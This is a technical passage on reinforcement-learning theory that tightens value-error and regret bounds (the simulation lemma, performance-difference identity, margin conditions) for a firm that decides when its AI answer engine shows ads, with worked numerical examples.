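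*Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (2026) contains a related result for undiscounted problems, in which the decision maker incurs a cost at each step until it reaches a goal. The proof has to show that a policy that reaches the goal in one model also reaches it in the other. The error bound is inversely proportional to the smallest cost per step, so it fails if some steps have zero cost. The advertising problem avoids this difficulty as long as ρ̄ is below 1, because the user then eventually subscribes or leaves under every policy.

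### Using the value that is really at stake

The bound of 2V_max on the difference between two futures is usually far too large, because it allows for one future worth V_max and another worth −V_max. If the firm can always show ads that at least cover their computing cost, no user has negative value and the difference is at most V_max, which halves the engagement term.

An even tighter bound is possible because the proof of part 1 uses the one-step bound only for F = V. The engagement error therefore needs to be multiplied only by the change in future value that one engagement makes, ρ₁V₁ − ρ₀V₀. In the example, an engagement turns a user worth 0.9 × 2.394 = 2.155 to the firm next period into a subscriber worth 10. This is a change of 7.845, whereas the published bound allows for 20. The one-step error is 0.95 × 0.01 × 7.845 = 0.0745, and dividing by 0.145 gives a bound of 0.51.

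The firm doesn't know V, but it can swap the two models in the argument. The change in future value is then computed from V̂, and ρ̄ has to be an upper limit on the true retention probability. With V̂ = 2.069, the change is 8.138 and the bound is 0.53, which is close to the bound computed from V.

The table compares the bounds for an error of 0.01 in each primitive, with the other primitives correct.

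| Primitive | Published bound | Adjusted for churn | Adjusted for churn and true stakes | Actual value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion m: 0.05 instead of 0.06 | 3.80 | 1.31 | 0.51 | 0.325 |
| Retention ρ: 0.91 instead of 0.90 | 1.90 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.114 |
| Ad-free payoff r: −0.11 instead of −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.051 |

All the bounds rank the three errors correctly, so even with the published version this firm would choose to focus on estimating conversion. The bounds are much less reliable for the sizes of the errors. The retention bound improves elevenfold because the value lost when an unsubscribed user leaves is 2.39, not 10.

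The bound on the value error can also use the average error over queries instead of the largest, because the value function depends only on the average one-step error in each state. If m̂ is off by 0.3 on a type of query that makes up 1% of the total and is exact on all others, the bound can use 0.003 instead of 0.3. The full error of 0.3 still applies to the action gap on the rare query.

The bound on the action gap is even looser than the bound on the value. In the example, the bound is 7.6 but the error is only 0.061, since the true gap is −0.047 and the estimated gap is 0.013. The proposition allows the errors in the two action values to add up, but here they mostly cancel. Because V̂ is too low, the firm undervalues both formats, ad-free answers by 0.339 and ads by 0.278. Only the difference between these errors affects the comparison, but it is enough to change the sign of the gap,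 so the firm shows ads. The resulting loss has to be calculated separately.

### The simulation lemma

Proposition B.6 is related to the simulation lemma, a standard result that Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. They used it to relate the number of times a learner has tried each action to the accuracy of its predicted values. The lemma compares the value of one fixed policy in two Markov decision processes with the same states and actions. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) extends it to policies that depend on the whole history, such as a rule against showing ads on two queries in a row, and covers errors in both payoffs and transitions.

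Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and differ by at most ε_R between the two processes. Let ε_T be the largest total difference between their next-state probabilities, adding up the absolute differences over all next states. If a model gives one outcome 0.01 too little probability, other outcomes get 0.01 too much, so ε_T is 0.02. In this form, the lemma bounds the value error of any policy by

ε_R / (1 − β) + β · ε_T / (2(1 − β)²).

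Kearns and Singh bounded the error in each next-state probability separately. In 2003, Sham Kakade, Kearns and John Langford instead bounded the error in the whole distribution, which is more convenient when there are many states because small errors in many probabilities can add up to a large total error.

The lemma applies to a fixed policy, while V̂ and V are the values of two different optimal policies. Jamieson points out in the lecture slides *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model* that the maxima of two functions can differ by no more than the largest difference between the functions. So if every policy's value is accurate to within some amount, the optimal value is accurate to within the same amount.

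*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) writes the transition part of the lemma as β · ε_T · V_max / (2(1 − β)), which makes it easier to compare with B. If departure counts as one more state, errors of ε_m and ε_ρ change the next-state probabilities by at most 2ε_m + 2ε_ρ in total. For non-negative payoffs the lemma therefore has (ε_m + ε_ρ) · V_max where Proposition B.6 has (2ε_m + ε_ρ) · V_max. The improvement comes from centring the values. Subtracting the same constant from every state's value doesn't change the difference between two averages, so the proof can treat values between 0 and V_max as if they were between −V_max/2 and V_max/2.

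### Counting the same error twice

The classical lemma becomes too loose at long horizons because its proof adds a new transition error of ε_T in every period. Its bound on the difference between the two models' state distributions after t periods is t · ε_T, which grows without limit. But two probability distributions can differ by at most 2, which happens when they have no outcome in common. At ε_T = 0.2, the bound after twenty periods is 4, twice the largest possible difference.

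Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, avoid this by tracking what the two distributions share. Take the smaller of the two probabilities for each state and add these up. The sum is the overlap, and it equals 1 minus half the total difference. If the next-state distributions differ by at most ε_T from any state, then each period preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the existing overlap. After t periods, the overlap is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t. It shrinks towards zero but can't become negative. (One line of the published proof takes a maximum over states where it needs a minimum, but the result is correct.)

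The value bound follows from the overlap. On the shared part of the distribution, payoffs differ by at most ε_R. On the rest, they differ by at most 1, since one model might pay 1 where the other pays nothing. The value error is therefore at most the sum over all periods t of

β^t · [1 − (1 − ε_R)(1 − ε_T/2)^t],

and adding up the two geometric series gives

1 / (1 − β) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − β(1 − ε_T/2)).

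Lobel and Parr prove with a two-state example that no smaller bound is possible if the analyst knows only ε_R and ε_T. In the true process, both states are permanent, and the payoff per period is 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one. The wrong model lowers the good state's payoff to 1 − ε_R and moves a user from the good state to the bad one with probability ε_T/2 each period. The good state's value in the true process differs from its value in the model by exactly the bound.

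Suppose β = 0.95, ε_R = 0 and ε_T = 0.2. The good state's true value is 20. In the wrong model, 10% of users fall into the bad state each period, so the good state is worth 1 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.9) = 6.9 and the error is 13.1. The new bound is also 13.1, while the old one is 38, almost twice the largest value any state can have. The denominator, 0.145, also appeared in the correction for churn, because the firm earns nothing more from a user who falls into the bad state, just as it earns nothing more from one who leaves forever.

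The new bound also helps a firm that plans over a fixed number of periods without discounting, a case Lobel and Parr cover in an appendix. For twenty periods and ε_T = 0.2, the old bound is 19 and the new one is 11.2, out of a possible 20.

For small errors the gain is modest, since the old bound is the linear approximation to the new one near zero. Payoffs in the small example range from −0.1 to 0.5, so bounds for payoffs between 0 and 1 have to be multiplied by 0.6. With ε_T = 0.02, the old bound is then 2.28 and the new one 1.92. Both are tighter than the published 3.8 but looser than the 1.31 that comes from correcting for churn alone, because a bound that is the best possible in the worst case can still be loose for a particular problem.

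In a simulated replacement problem, the classical bound was much larger than the actual value error. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, simulated the owner of an engine who decides each period whether to keep or replace it, with low and high mileage as the only states. For each of eight sample sizes, Rawat drew 200 datasets, estimated the transition probabilities, solved the estimated model and compared the value error with a version of the bound that omits the factor of one half. All 1,600 fitted models satisfied the bound. With 25 observations per state and action, the average value error was 0.50 and the average bound was 14.0. With 5,000 observations, they were 0.036 and 1.02.

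The bound was about 28 times the actual error throughout, and both shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. A firm could use such a bound to judge how much a larger log would help, but not to estimate its current error in money. The bound is loose partly because it applies the same error to every state in every period, while only one of the four transition probabilities in the problem is uncertain.

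### Counting how often each error matters

For a fixed policy, *Approximate Planning* gives an exact identity rather than an inequality. The difference between the policy's estimated and true values equals the discounted sum of its one-step errors over the states it visits in the estimated model. Each one-step error is computed with the policy's true value function. Jamieson derives the same result with matrices.

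In the example, the policy of always giving ad-free answers has a one-step error of 0.0745 in each period that the user remains unsubscribed. The discounted number of such periods in the estimated model is 1 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9) = 5.33, so the policy's value error is 0.0745 × 5.33 = 0.397, which equals the difference between 2.394 and 1.997. The bound of 0.51 was higher because it was calculated with 1 / 0.145 = 6.9 periods, which does not account for users who leave the unsubscribed state by subscribing.

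The last step, from 0.397 to the true error of 0.325, comes from the choice between formats. The estimated value can't fall below 2.069, because the firm can switch to ads and the value of ads doesn't depend on m. No such limit applies when m̂ is too high. With m̂ = 0.07, the estimated value is 2.758 and its error is 0.364, larger than the error from an equal underestimate of m.

*Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (2026) weights the errors in payoffs and transitions by how often a policy reaches each state and action. Its version of the identity counts visits in the true process and uses values from the fitted model. The version above does the reverse, but both give the same total. An error in a state that few users reach therefore adds little to that total. However, the firm doesn't know the true visit frequencies under a policy it hasn't tried.

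*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that, because the classical analysis is already tight, improvements have to come from how analysts train their models. I think this conclusion is too strong. The bound is tight for an analyst who knows only the largest errors. A firm that also has estimates of churn, visits and the value of each future can get a much smaller bound from the same model, as the fall from 3.8 to 0.51 shows.

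How the model is trained still matters. Rawat describes value-aware model learning, a family of methods that train a model to predict future values accurately rather than to match every outcome. In the advertising problem, such a method would put most weight on predicting engagement in states where one more engagement changes a user's value a lot, such as just below the subscription threshold, and would tolerate larger errors where it changes the value very little. However, the model may be accurate only for the policies and value functions used in training, so a firm that later changes its prices or ad policy may need a different model.

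All these bounds count any wrong state as a full error, even if it is almost the same as the true one. That is too pessimistic when the firm has to estimate the update rules and predicts s = 4.9 for a user who is really at s = 5. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) gives a bound that depends on the distance between the predicted and true states. It requires deterministic dynamics, and the policy, payoffs and updates must change smoothly with the state. A rule that switches between two formats at a cutoff violates this smoothness condition, as does a subscription that starts at a threshold. If the threshold is 5, the user at s = 5 is a subscriber worth 10 in the small example, but the estimated model treats the same user as someone who might still leave.

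## When the learned policy chooses wrongly and what that costs

An error in the value function costs the firm nothing unless it changes a decision. In the small example, estimating m at 0.05 moved the action gap from −0.047 to 0.013, and the firm switched from ad-free answers to ads. If the true gap had been −0.2, an error of that size would not have changed the choice. Zhang and colleagues make this precise in Proposition B.6. Part 3 describes decisions that the plug-in policy is sure to get right, and part 4 bounds the money it can lose on the others.

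### Decisions that must be right

The largest error in the estimated gap over all states and queries, ε_Δ, is at most 2B / (1 − β) by part 2 of the proposition. Here B is the bound on the error from applying the estimated Bellman operator once.

Suppose that at some state and query the ad is better by more than ε_Δ. Then Δ̂ ≥ Δ − ε_Δ > 0, and the plug-in policy shows the ad. If the ad-free answer is better by more than ε_Δ, then Δ̂ ≤ Δ + ε_Δ < 0, and the plug-in policy withholds the ad. So ĝ and g* choose the same format wherever

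|Δ(s, c, q)| > 2B / (1 − β),

which is part 3. It follows that wherever the two policies differ, |Δ| is at most ε_Δ. The plug-in policy can go wrong only on close calls, and no single mistake costs more than the error in the gap that caused it.

When Δ = 0, the optimal policy shows an ad by convention, but a tiny error can push Δ̂ below zero and make the plug-in policy withhold it. The policies then disagree without any loss of value. This disagreement may persist however much data the firm collects, so Corollary B.7 excludes ties when it concludes that the two choices eventually match as the errors shrink to zero. The same convention is the reason for the strict inequality in part 3. If the ad-free answer is better by exactly ε_Δ, the estimated gap can be zero, and the firm then shows the ad by mistake.

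The argument extends to more than two actions. A firm might choose between no ad, a sponsored link and a sponsored paragraph. Let e be the largest error in any estimated action value, which is at most B / (1 − β). If the best format beats every other by more than 2e, then

Q̂(best) ≥ Q(best) − e > Q(other) + e ≥ Q̂(other),

and the plug-in policy picks it. The threshold is 2B / (1 − β) again, however many formats there are. (More formats do mean more quantities to estimate from the same logs, so B will usually be larger.) If several formats tie for best, the policy picks one of them provided that all the rest are worse by more than 2e. And even when there is a close competitor, the policy never picks a format more than 2e below the best. A firm with ten formats may be unsure which of two is better and still be able to rule out the other eight.

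### Certifying a decision from data

Part 3 depends on the true gap Δ, which the firm doesn't know, but the firm can make the same argument from the estimated gap Δ̂. Suppose it computes from its logs a number U that, with 95% confidence, is at least |Δ̂ − Δ|. If |Δ̂| > U, the firm can be 95% confident that Δ has the same sign as Δ̂, and therefore that it has chosen the better format.

A decision that fails this test may still be right. When the confidence bound holds, a decision with a true gap of more than 2U always passes, because |Δ̂| ≥ |Δ| − U > U. If the true gap is between U and 2U, the firm still makes the right choice, but the decision may fail the test.

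To find U, the firm needs a confidence bound for each estimated primitive. Jamieson uses Hoeffding's inequality: with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of n independent observations between 0 and 1 lies within √(log(2/δ) / (2n)) of the true mean. With δ = 0.05, the estimate of m is accurate to within 0.043 for 1,000 logged ad-free answers and 0.0043 for 100,000.

The bound on the error in the gap depends heavily on the method used to derive it from the error in m̂. With β = 0.95 and V_max = 10, the published bound allows the gap to be off by up to 760 times the error in m̂. To certify a gap of −0.047 with this bound, the firm would need to estimate m to within 0.00006, which would take about 480 million ad-free answers.

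Alternatively, the firm can solve the model again at both ends of the confidence interval for m. In the example, the ad-free answer is better whenever m is above the break-even point of 0.0517, so the firm only needs the whole interval to lie above that point. If m̂ comes out at 0.06, about 27,000 answers are enough with Hoeffding's inequality, and about 3,200 with the normal approximation. When several primitives are uncertain, the firm has to check that no combination of values within the intervals reverses the choice. This takes more computing, which costs much less than collecting more data.

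A firm that certifies a thousand decisions at 95% confidence each can expect up to fifty of the confidence bounds to fail. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, it can replace log(2/δ) with log(2K/δ), where K is the number of estimates. For K = 1,000, this widens each interval by about 70%, so the firm needs nearly three times as many observations per estimate to restore the original width.

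These certificates account only for sampling noise. In the confounded log described earlier, the estimate of m converges to 0.036, so with 100,000 rows the firm would wrongly certify the decision to show ads.

### Errors that both formats share

The published bound on the gap adds the errors in the two action values, but an error that affects both formats the same way mostly cancels when the firm subtracts one value from the other.

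If the firm overestimates the cost of serving unsubscribed users by 0.01, the estimated payoff of each format is 0.01 too low. V̂ is then 2.343, an error of 0.051. The estimated gap is −0.050, an error of less than 0.003, while the published bound allows an error of up to 0.4.

As Zhang and colleagues note, a shared serving cost can affect the choice only through later periods. In the example, the user is still present and unsubscribed next period with probability 0.9 after an ad and 0.846 after an ad-free answer. An error in the value of an unsubscribed user therefore changes the gap by 0.95 × (0.9 − 0.846), or about 0.05, times that error.

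Errors in retention also largely cancel. If the firm estimates ρ at 0.91 instead of 0.90, V̂ is off by 0.114 but the gap is off by only 0.007. An error in the conversion probability doesn't cancel, because it affects only the ad-free answer. An estimate of 0.05 instead of 0.06 moves the gap by 0.061. This conversion error is about three times as harmful as the retention error for predicting what users are worth, and about eight times as harmful for choosing a format. A firm that mainly wants good decisions should therefore focus on measuring how the formats differ.

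The error cancels only if both formats share it. If ads drive people away in a way the model leaves out, the retention estimate is wrong for only one format, and the estimated gap between the two can be badly off.

### Shorter horizons and social welfare

Zhang and colleagues also apply the same-sign argument to two changes to the problem that are unrelated to estimation. In Proposition B.3, a firm plans only T periods ahead. Ignoring later periods changes the gap by at most 2R_max · β^T / (1 − β), where R_max is the largest payoff in one period, so the firm makes the same choice as one that plans forever wherever the true gap is larger than this bound.

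In the small example, R_max is 0.5 and the bound falls below the gap of 0.047 once T reaches 118. Solving the finite problems directly shows that a firm begins with an ad-free answer if it plans over 44 or more periods. With a shorter horizon it begins with an ad, because it doesn't count enough of the subscription income. The proposition is correct, but the horizon it requires is more than twice as long as necessary.

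Proposition B.5 compares the policy that maximizes revenue with the one that maximizes welfare, which also counts the user's benefit. If that benefit is at most U_max per query before subscription, and counting it changes the payoff in any period, before or after subscription, by at most ε, the two policies agree wherever the revenue gap exceeds 2U_max + 2βε / (1 − β).

Suppose users in the example gain 0.01 from every answer, with or without an ad, and 0.01 per period as subscribers. The threshold is then 0.40, far above the gap of 0.047, so the proposition does not determine whether the two policies agree. They do agree, because the benefit is the same under both formats and mostly cancels. It shifts the gap by only 0.006, further towards ad-free answers.

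### Adding up the mistakes

The total cost of the plug-in policy depends on how often it meets the decisions it gets wrong. To add up the losses, consider a firm that follows ĝ for the first k periods and the optimal policy from then on. At k = 0 it earns the optimal value V. As k grows, its value approaches V^ĝ, because discounting shrinks everything that happens after the switch. Each time k rises by one, a single decision changes from optimal to ĝ's choice, with optimal decisions afterwards. If the two formats differ, that change costs |Δ|, by the definition of the action gap. Summing over all periods gives an exact formula for the regret:

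V − V^ĝ = Σ_t β^t · E_ĝ[ |Δ(s_t, c_t, q_t)| · 1{ĝ and g* differ in period t} ].

The expectation is over real users whom the firm treats according to ĝ. Users who have subscribed or left contribute nothing.

This is a case of the performance-difference identity, which Kakade and Langford (2002) proved for any two policies in the same decision process in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. Their version multiplies all values by 1 − β. The lecture note *Performance Difference Lemma* gives the identity without this scaling, and also gives a version for a fixed number of periods, in which the sum stops at the last period.

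Part 4 of Proposition B.6 follows at once. The plug-in policy differs from the optimal one only where |Δ| ≤ ε_Δ, so no term in the expectation exceeds ε_Δ, and the discount weights add up to 1 / (1 − β). The regret is therefore at most

ε_Δ / (1 − β) ≤ 2B / (1 − β)².

Zhang and colleagues reach the same result by a contraction argument, applied to the Bellman operator that always uses ĝ's choice.

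Suppose payoffs lie between −1 and 1, β is 0.95, and all three estimated primitives may be off by 0.01. Then V_max is 20 and

B = 0.01 + 0.95 × (2 × 0.01 + 0.01) × 20 = 0.58,

so the bound on regret is 2 × 0.58 / 0.0025 = 464. But every policy's value lies between −20 and 20, so no regret can exceed 40. Errors of one percentage point are small by the standards of most logs, and the bound gives this firm no information at all.

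One reason is that the proof assumes the worst mistake in every period. A more basic reason is that the gap error depends on V̂ and so already contains the errors of all future periods. Multiplying it by the number of periods counts those errors repeatedly.

### Comparing whole policies

A different argument removes one factor of 1 / (1 − β). It needs the value of each policy in both models. Write V^g for the true value of a policy g and V̂^g for its value in the estimated model. Then V is V^{g*}, because g* is optimal in the true model, and V̂ is V̂^ĝ, because ĝ is optimal in the estimated one. The regret is the sum of three differences:

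V^{g*} − V^ĝ = (V^{g*} − V̂^{g*}) + (V̂^{g*} − V̂^ĝ) + (V̂^ĝ − V^ĝ).

The middle difference can't be positive, because no policy beats ĝ in the estimated model. Each of the others compares one fixed policy in the two models. The bound B on the one-step error holds for each format separately, before taking the maximum, so the proof of part 1 also works for a fixed policy and bounds each of these differences by B / (1 − β). The result is

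V − V^ĝ ≤ 2B / (1 − β).

Lobel and Parr give this decomposition and note that any improvement to the simulation lemma, which bounds the error in a fixed policy's value, also improves the bound on regret. At β = 0.95, the new bound is one-twentieth of the published one under the same assumptions. In the case with errors of 0.01, it falls from 464 to 23.2, which is below the maximum of 40.

The factor of 20 has an even larger effect on how much data the firm needs. The published bound guarantees a regret of at most 1, the most the firm can earn in a single period, only if the errors in each primitive are no larger than about 0.00002. The new bound gives the same guarantee with errors of about 0.0004. Since sampling errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, a firm relying on the published bound would collect 400 times as much data.

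Jamieson's slides explain why this argument needs more data in some problems. The plug-in policy depends on the data, so the analyst can't choose it in advance and check its value alone. One simple solution is to estimate the value of every possible policy accurately at once. When each action can lead to any of a large number of states, that means estimating the whole distribution over next states, which takes many more observations than estimating the optimal value function. The argument adds no such requirement in the generative-engine model, because the update rules are known, an answer leads to only two possible states depending on whether the user engages, and Proposition B.6 already assumes that the estimates are accurate everywhere.

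### Why an accurate value function is not enough

The comparison of whole policies works because V̂ is the exact solution of a model that is close to the truth. Methods such as Q-learning produce their estimates without solving a model. For such estimates, the classical result is due to Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*. If an estimate is within ε of the true value function in every state, and the decision maker acts greedily on it while knowing the true payoffs and transition probabilities, the regret is at most

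2βε / (1 − β).

A greedy choice can lose up to 2βε because the estimate may be ε too high for the next state under one action and ε too low under another. The decision maker may repeat this loss in every period. Singh and Yee's bound tightened an earlier one by Dimitri Bertsekas by a factor of β. They also cover errors in the payoffs, which add twice their size to the loss per period, and errors in action values, for which the bound is 2ε / (1 − β).

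Setting ε = B / (1 − β) in the bound for action values gives 2B / (1 − β)², which is part 4 of Proposition B.6. The published bound therefore holds for any action-value estimates of the same accuracy, and doesn't use the fact that the plug-in values came from solving a model.

The online notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) describe the classical bound as quite likely loose. It is loose for most problems, but a two-state example shows that no smaller bound can hold for every estimate. In state 1 the decision maker can stay, for a reward of −1.9 per period, or move to state 2, where this and all later rewards are zero. Moving is optimal, so the true value of both states is zero. Suppose the estimated values are 1 for state 1 and −1 for state 2, so ε = 1. With β = 0.95, staying appears to be worth −1.9 + 0.95 × 1 = −0.95, and moving appears to be worth 0.95 × (−1) = −0.95. Because the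 two actions look equally good, a greedy policy may stay, and it then stays forever. The loss is 1.9 / 0.05 = 38, which equals the classical bound.

A plug-in method whose value error is known to be at most 1 because B / (1 − β) = 1 can lose no more than 2. The difference is that a plug-in value function has to be consistent with the estimated model, in which the value of a state equals today's payoff plus the discounted value of the next state. The estimate in the two-state example violates this condition badly, since it gives state 1 a positive value even though the payoff from staying there is −1.9 per period. To get these values from a model in which only the payoffs are wrong, the analyst would have to misjudge a payoff in state 1 by 1.95, whereas the plug-in method with the same guarantee on its values has one-step errors of at most B = 0.05.

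The extra factor therefore appears in standard guarantees for methods that skip the model. One such method, fitted Q-iteration, repeatedly fits a regression to today's payoff plus the discounted value from the previous fit. The lecture notes *Certainty Equivalence* bound its regret by 2 / (1 − β) times the largest error in its action values. This favours the plug-in method, although a larger worst-case bound doesn't prove that fitted Q-iteration loses more money in practice.

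The classical bound is still useful in the plug-in method because it limits the planning error. The firm knows every payoff and probability in the estimated model, so Singh and Yee's result applies. If the computed values are within ε of V̂, stopping value iteration early adds at most 2βε / (1 − β) to the regret.

Singh and Yee acknowledge that nobody can compute ε without knowing the exact solution. They suggest instead applying the Bellman operator once more, taking the largest change in any state, and dividing it by 1 − β. The firm can do this with its estimated operator. In the small example, 206 rounds of value iteration starting from zero are enough to keep the planning part of the regret below 0.01 even in the worst case. But the firm can't run the same check with the true operator, so the check measures how well the firm has solved its model and provides no evidence that the model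 is right.

### The flipped decision

With m̂ = 0.05, the firm in the small example shows ads to everyone who hasn't subscribed. Its regret is the 0.325 found earlier for constant ads, or about 14% of the user's value under the optimal policy. By the performance-difference identity, the firm loses 0.047 on each decision over 1 / 0.145 = 6.9 discounted periods.

Kakade and Langford's identity also holds with the two policies swapped. A firm that normally shows ads would gain 0.064 by giving one ad-free answer and then returning to ads. Under the optimal policy, a user spends 5.09 discounted periods unsubscribed, fewer than 6.9 because some users subscribe. Multiplying 0.064 by 5.09 again gives 0.325. The gain from one better decision is larger than 0.047 here because returning to ads afterwards lowers the value of keeping the user unsubscribed.

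Lobel and Parr's decomposition gives the same total. The optimal policy's value is 0.397 too low in the estimated model, where always showing ads beats that policy by 0.072. The estimated value of always showing ads is exactly right, so the regret is 0.397 − 0.072 + 0 = 0.325.

The table compares the regret bounds for this error, including the previous section's refinements for churn and for the value at stake in a conversion.

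| Method | Bound on regret |
|---|---|
| Published bound, 2B / (1 − β)² | 152 |
| Comparison of whole policies, 2B / (1 − β) | 7.6 |
| The same, adjusted for churn | 2.6 |
| The same, adjusted for churn and true stakes | 0.51 |
| The same, with the exact value errors of both policies | 0.397 |
| Actual regret | 0.325 |

The row for true stakes counts only the error for the optimal policy, since the firm can see that the value of always showing ads doesn't depend on m. With better inputs, the argument from single decisions also gives a good bound of 0.42, which is the actual gap error of 0.061 divided by 0.145. Most of the difference between 152 and 0.325 comes from the worst-case inputs, and only a factor of 20 comes from the choice of argument.

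Regret also behaves very differently from value error, as the next table shows for several estimates of m when the true value is 0.06.

| Estimate m̂ | Estimated value V̂ | Estimated gap Δ̂ | Choice | Error in value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2.069 | +0.168 | Ads | −0.325 | 0.325 |
| 0.05 | 2.069 | +0.013 | Ads | −0.325 | 0.325 |
| 0.053 | 2.120 | −0.007 | Ad-free | −0.274 | 0 |
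| 0.06 | 2.394 | −0.047 | Ad-free | 0 | 0 |
| 0.09 | 3.402 | −0.193 | Ad-free | +1.007 | 0 |

A firm that estimates m at 0.09 overvalues each user by 42% but loses nothing by its choice of format. It may still lose money elsewhere, for instance by paying too much to attract new users. An estimate of 0.053 is only slightly more accurate than 0.05, but it is above the break-even point, so the regret is zero. Below the break-even point, the regret doesn't depend on the estimate, because the firm shows ads to everyone whether m̂ is 0.05 or 0.03.

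Overestimates are harmless here only because the true m is above 0.0517. If the true m were 0.045, showing ads would be better, and a firm that estimated m at 0.06 would lose 0.284 per user by withholding them.

The firm can't know in advance which row of the table will apply. With 1,000 logged ad-free answers, it has a one-in-seven chance of choosing ads, and its expected regret is about 0.045 per user, or 2% of what a user is worth.

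## Faster learning when close calls are rare

The regret bounds so far shrink in proportion to the estimation error, so halving a bound means halving the error, which usually takes four times as much data. Actual regret often falls faster, because better estimates reduce both the number of wrong decisions and the value lost to each one. The plug-in policy goes wrong only where the action gap is smaller than the error in the estimated gap, and a mistake there loses at most the gap in value. If halving the error also halves the share of decisions that are close enough to get wrong, regret falls to a quarter.

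### The margin condition

The size of this effect depends on how many close calls the firm faces. The margin condition puts a limit on them. It requires that, for some constants C and α ≥ 0,

P(0 < |Δ| ≤ δ) ≤ C · δ^α for every δ > 0,

where the probability is taken over the decisions that come up. It leaves out ties, which cost nothing.

With α = 0 and C = 1, the condition is always true, so it doesn't restrict the gaps. With α = 1, the share of decisions with a gap below δ shrinks in proportion to δ. This happens if queries are spread evenly by profitability and the gap crosses zero in a straight line. If the gap flattened out near zero, like the cube of the distance from the cutoff, α would be only 1/3 and there would be many more close calls. With α = ∞, every gap is either exactly zero or at least some fixed size.

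The condition comes from classification theory, where the task is to predict a yes-or-no label, such as whether an email is spam. A plug-in classifier estimates the probability η(x) that an item with features x has the label yes, and predicts yes if the estimate is at least 1/2. Wherever it disagrees with the best possible rule, its chance of error is higher by |2η(x) − 1|, which plays the same role as the action gap.

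Plug-in classifiers had a poor reputation because the standard bound on their extra error is twice the average error in the estimate of η. For flexible estimators, that average shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/2), and much more slowly with many features. In *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, Audibert and Tsybakov (2007) disproved two conjectures that earlier work had suggested: that no classifier's extra error can shrink faster than 1/n, and that plug-in classifiers generally learn more slowly than methods that pick the rule with the fewest errors on the data. If large errors in the estimate of η are exponentially unlikely, the extra error is of the order of the typical estimation error raised to the power 1 + α. With a typical error of n^(−1/2), this is 1/n for α = 1 and smaller for larger α.

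The result also holds for a policy that chooses once between two actions, such as two treatments for a patient. Luedtke and Chambaz (2017), in *Faster Rates for Policy Learning*, state that the regret is at most of the order of the largest estimation error to the power 1 + α. If the analyst can bound only the root-mean-square error, the power falls to 2(1 + α)/(2 + α), because the average error can be small even when errors on a minority of decisions are large. For α = 1 the powers are 2 and 4/3, so an error of 0.01 becomes 0.0001 and 0.002 respectively, apart from constants. They also point out that some condition of this kind is unavoidable, because without one there is always a harder problem with more decisions where the two actions have nearly equal value, and the worst-case regret over all problems falls no faster than n^(−1/2).

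### Two actions over many periods

Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the argument to sequences of decisions. He started from an observation familiar to practitioners, that a learned policy is often nearly optimal while its estimated values are still far off. In the mountain-car problem, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the learner can reach the top in the fewest possible steps despite poor value estimates.

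The proof is short when there are two actions. Let e be the largest error in any estimated action value. The learned policy can choose wrongly only if the gap is at most 2e, so a single decision loses at most 2e if 0 < |Δ| ≤ 2e, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the margin condition holds for the states that the optimal policy visits in the long run. The average loss per decision over those states is then at most

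2e · C · (2e)^α = C · (2e)^(1+α).

The losses still have to be added up over all periods, and the learned policy may visit different states from the optimal one. Suppose that no policy, in any period, makes any state more than K times as likely as it is in the long run under the optimal policy. Then the performance-difference identity gives

regret ≤ K · C · (2e)^(1+α) / (1 − β).

Farahmand writes ζ for α and uses a slightly sharper version of K / (1 − β). With α = 0 and C = K = 1, the bound reduces to 2e / (1 − β), which is Singh and Yee's bound for errors in action values.

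To illustrate the effect, Farahmand ran value iteration on a random walk along a chain of 500 states with β = 0.95. Over k rounds, the error in the action values fell roughly as β^k, as expected from the contraction argument, but the regret fell roughly as β^(1.85k). At these rates, the error takes 90 rounds to shrink by a factor of a hundred, while the regret takes 49. The theorem would give the exponent of 1.85 for α = 0.85. Because the model was known exactly, all the error came from stopping the calculation early, so the example does not directly test the effect of sampling noise.

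The factor K makes the bound useless for the generative engine. Every user eventually subscribes or leaves, so under the optimal policy no unsubscribed users remain in the long run. K is therefore infinite, however rare close calls are among users who are still deciding.

### Large errors that are possible but unlikely

In *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021) avoid this problem by using discounted visits, so a user's early periods count even if the user later leaves. They require the margin condition to hold, with the same constants, for the discounted visits of every policy the method might produce. They also allow more than two actions, defining the gap as the difference between the best action value and the highest value below it.

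Their theorem also allows for estimates from data that have a typical error a_n but no fixed maximum error. It assumes that the chance that any action value is off by more than δ is at most c · exp(−δ² / a_n²) for δ ≥ a_n, so larger errors are possible but increasingly unlikely. The proof uses a technique called peeling, which sorts mistakes into layers by how much value they lose.

The bottom layer contains mistakes that cost at most 2a_n. By the margin condition, they can occur on a share of at most C · (2a_n)^α of decisions, so they add at most C · (2a_n)^(1+α) to the average loss. Layer i contains mistakes that cost between 2^i · a_n and 2^(i+1) · a_n. Each layer covers more decisions than the one below, and the mistakes in it cost more. But a mistake in layer i requires some action value to be off by at least 2^(i−1) · a_n, which has a probability of at most c · exp(−4^(i−1)). Relative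 to the bound for the bottom layer, layer i therefore adds at most

c · 2^(i(1+α)) · exp(−4^(i−1)).

For α = 1, the first three layers above the bottom add 1.47c, 0.29c and 0.000007c. The exponential shrinks faster than the other factors grow, so the sum is finite and the expected regret is at most a constant times C · a_n^(1+α) / (1 − β). If a_n shrinks as n^(−1/2), expected regret falls as n^(−(1+α)/2), which is 1/n for α = 1.

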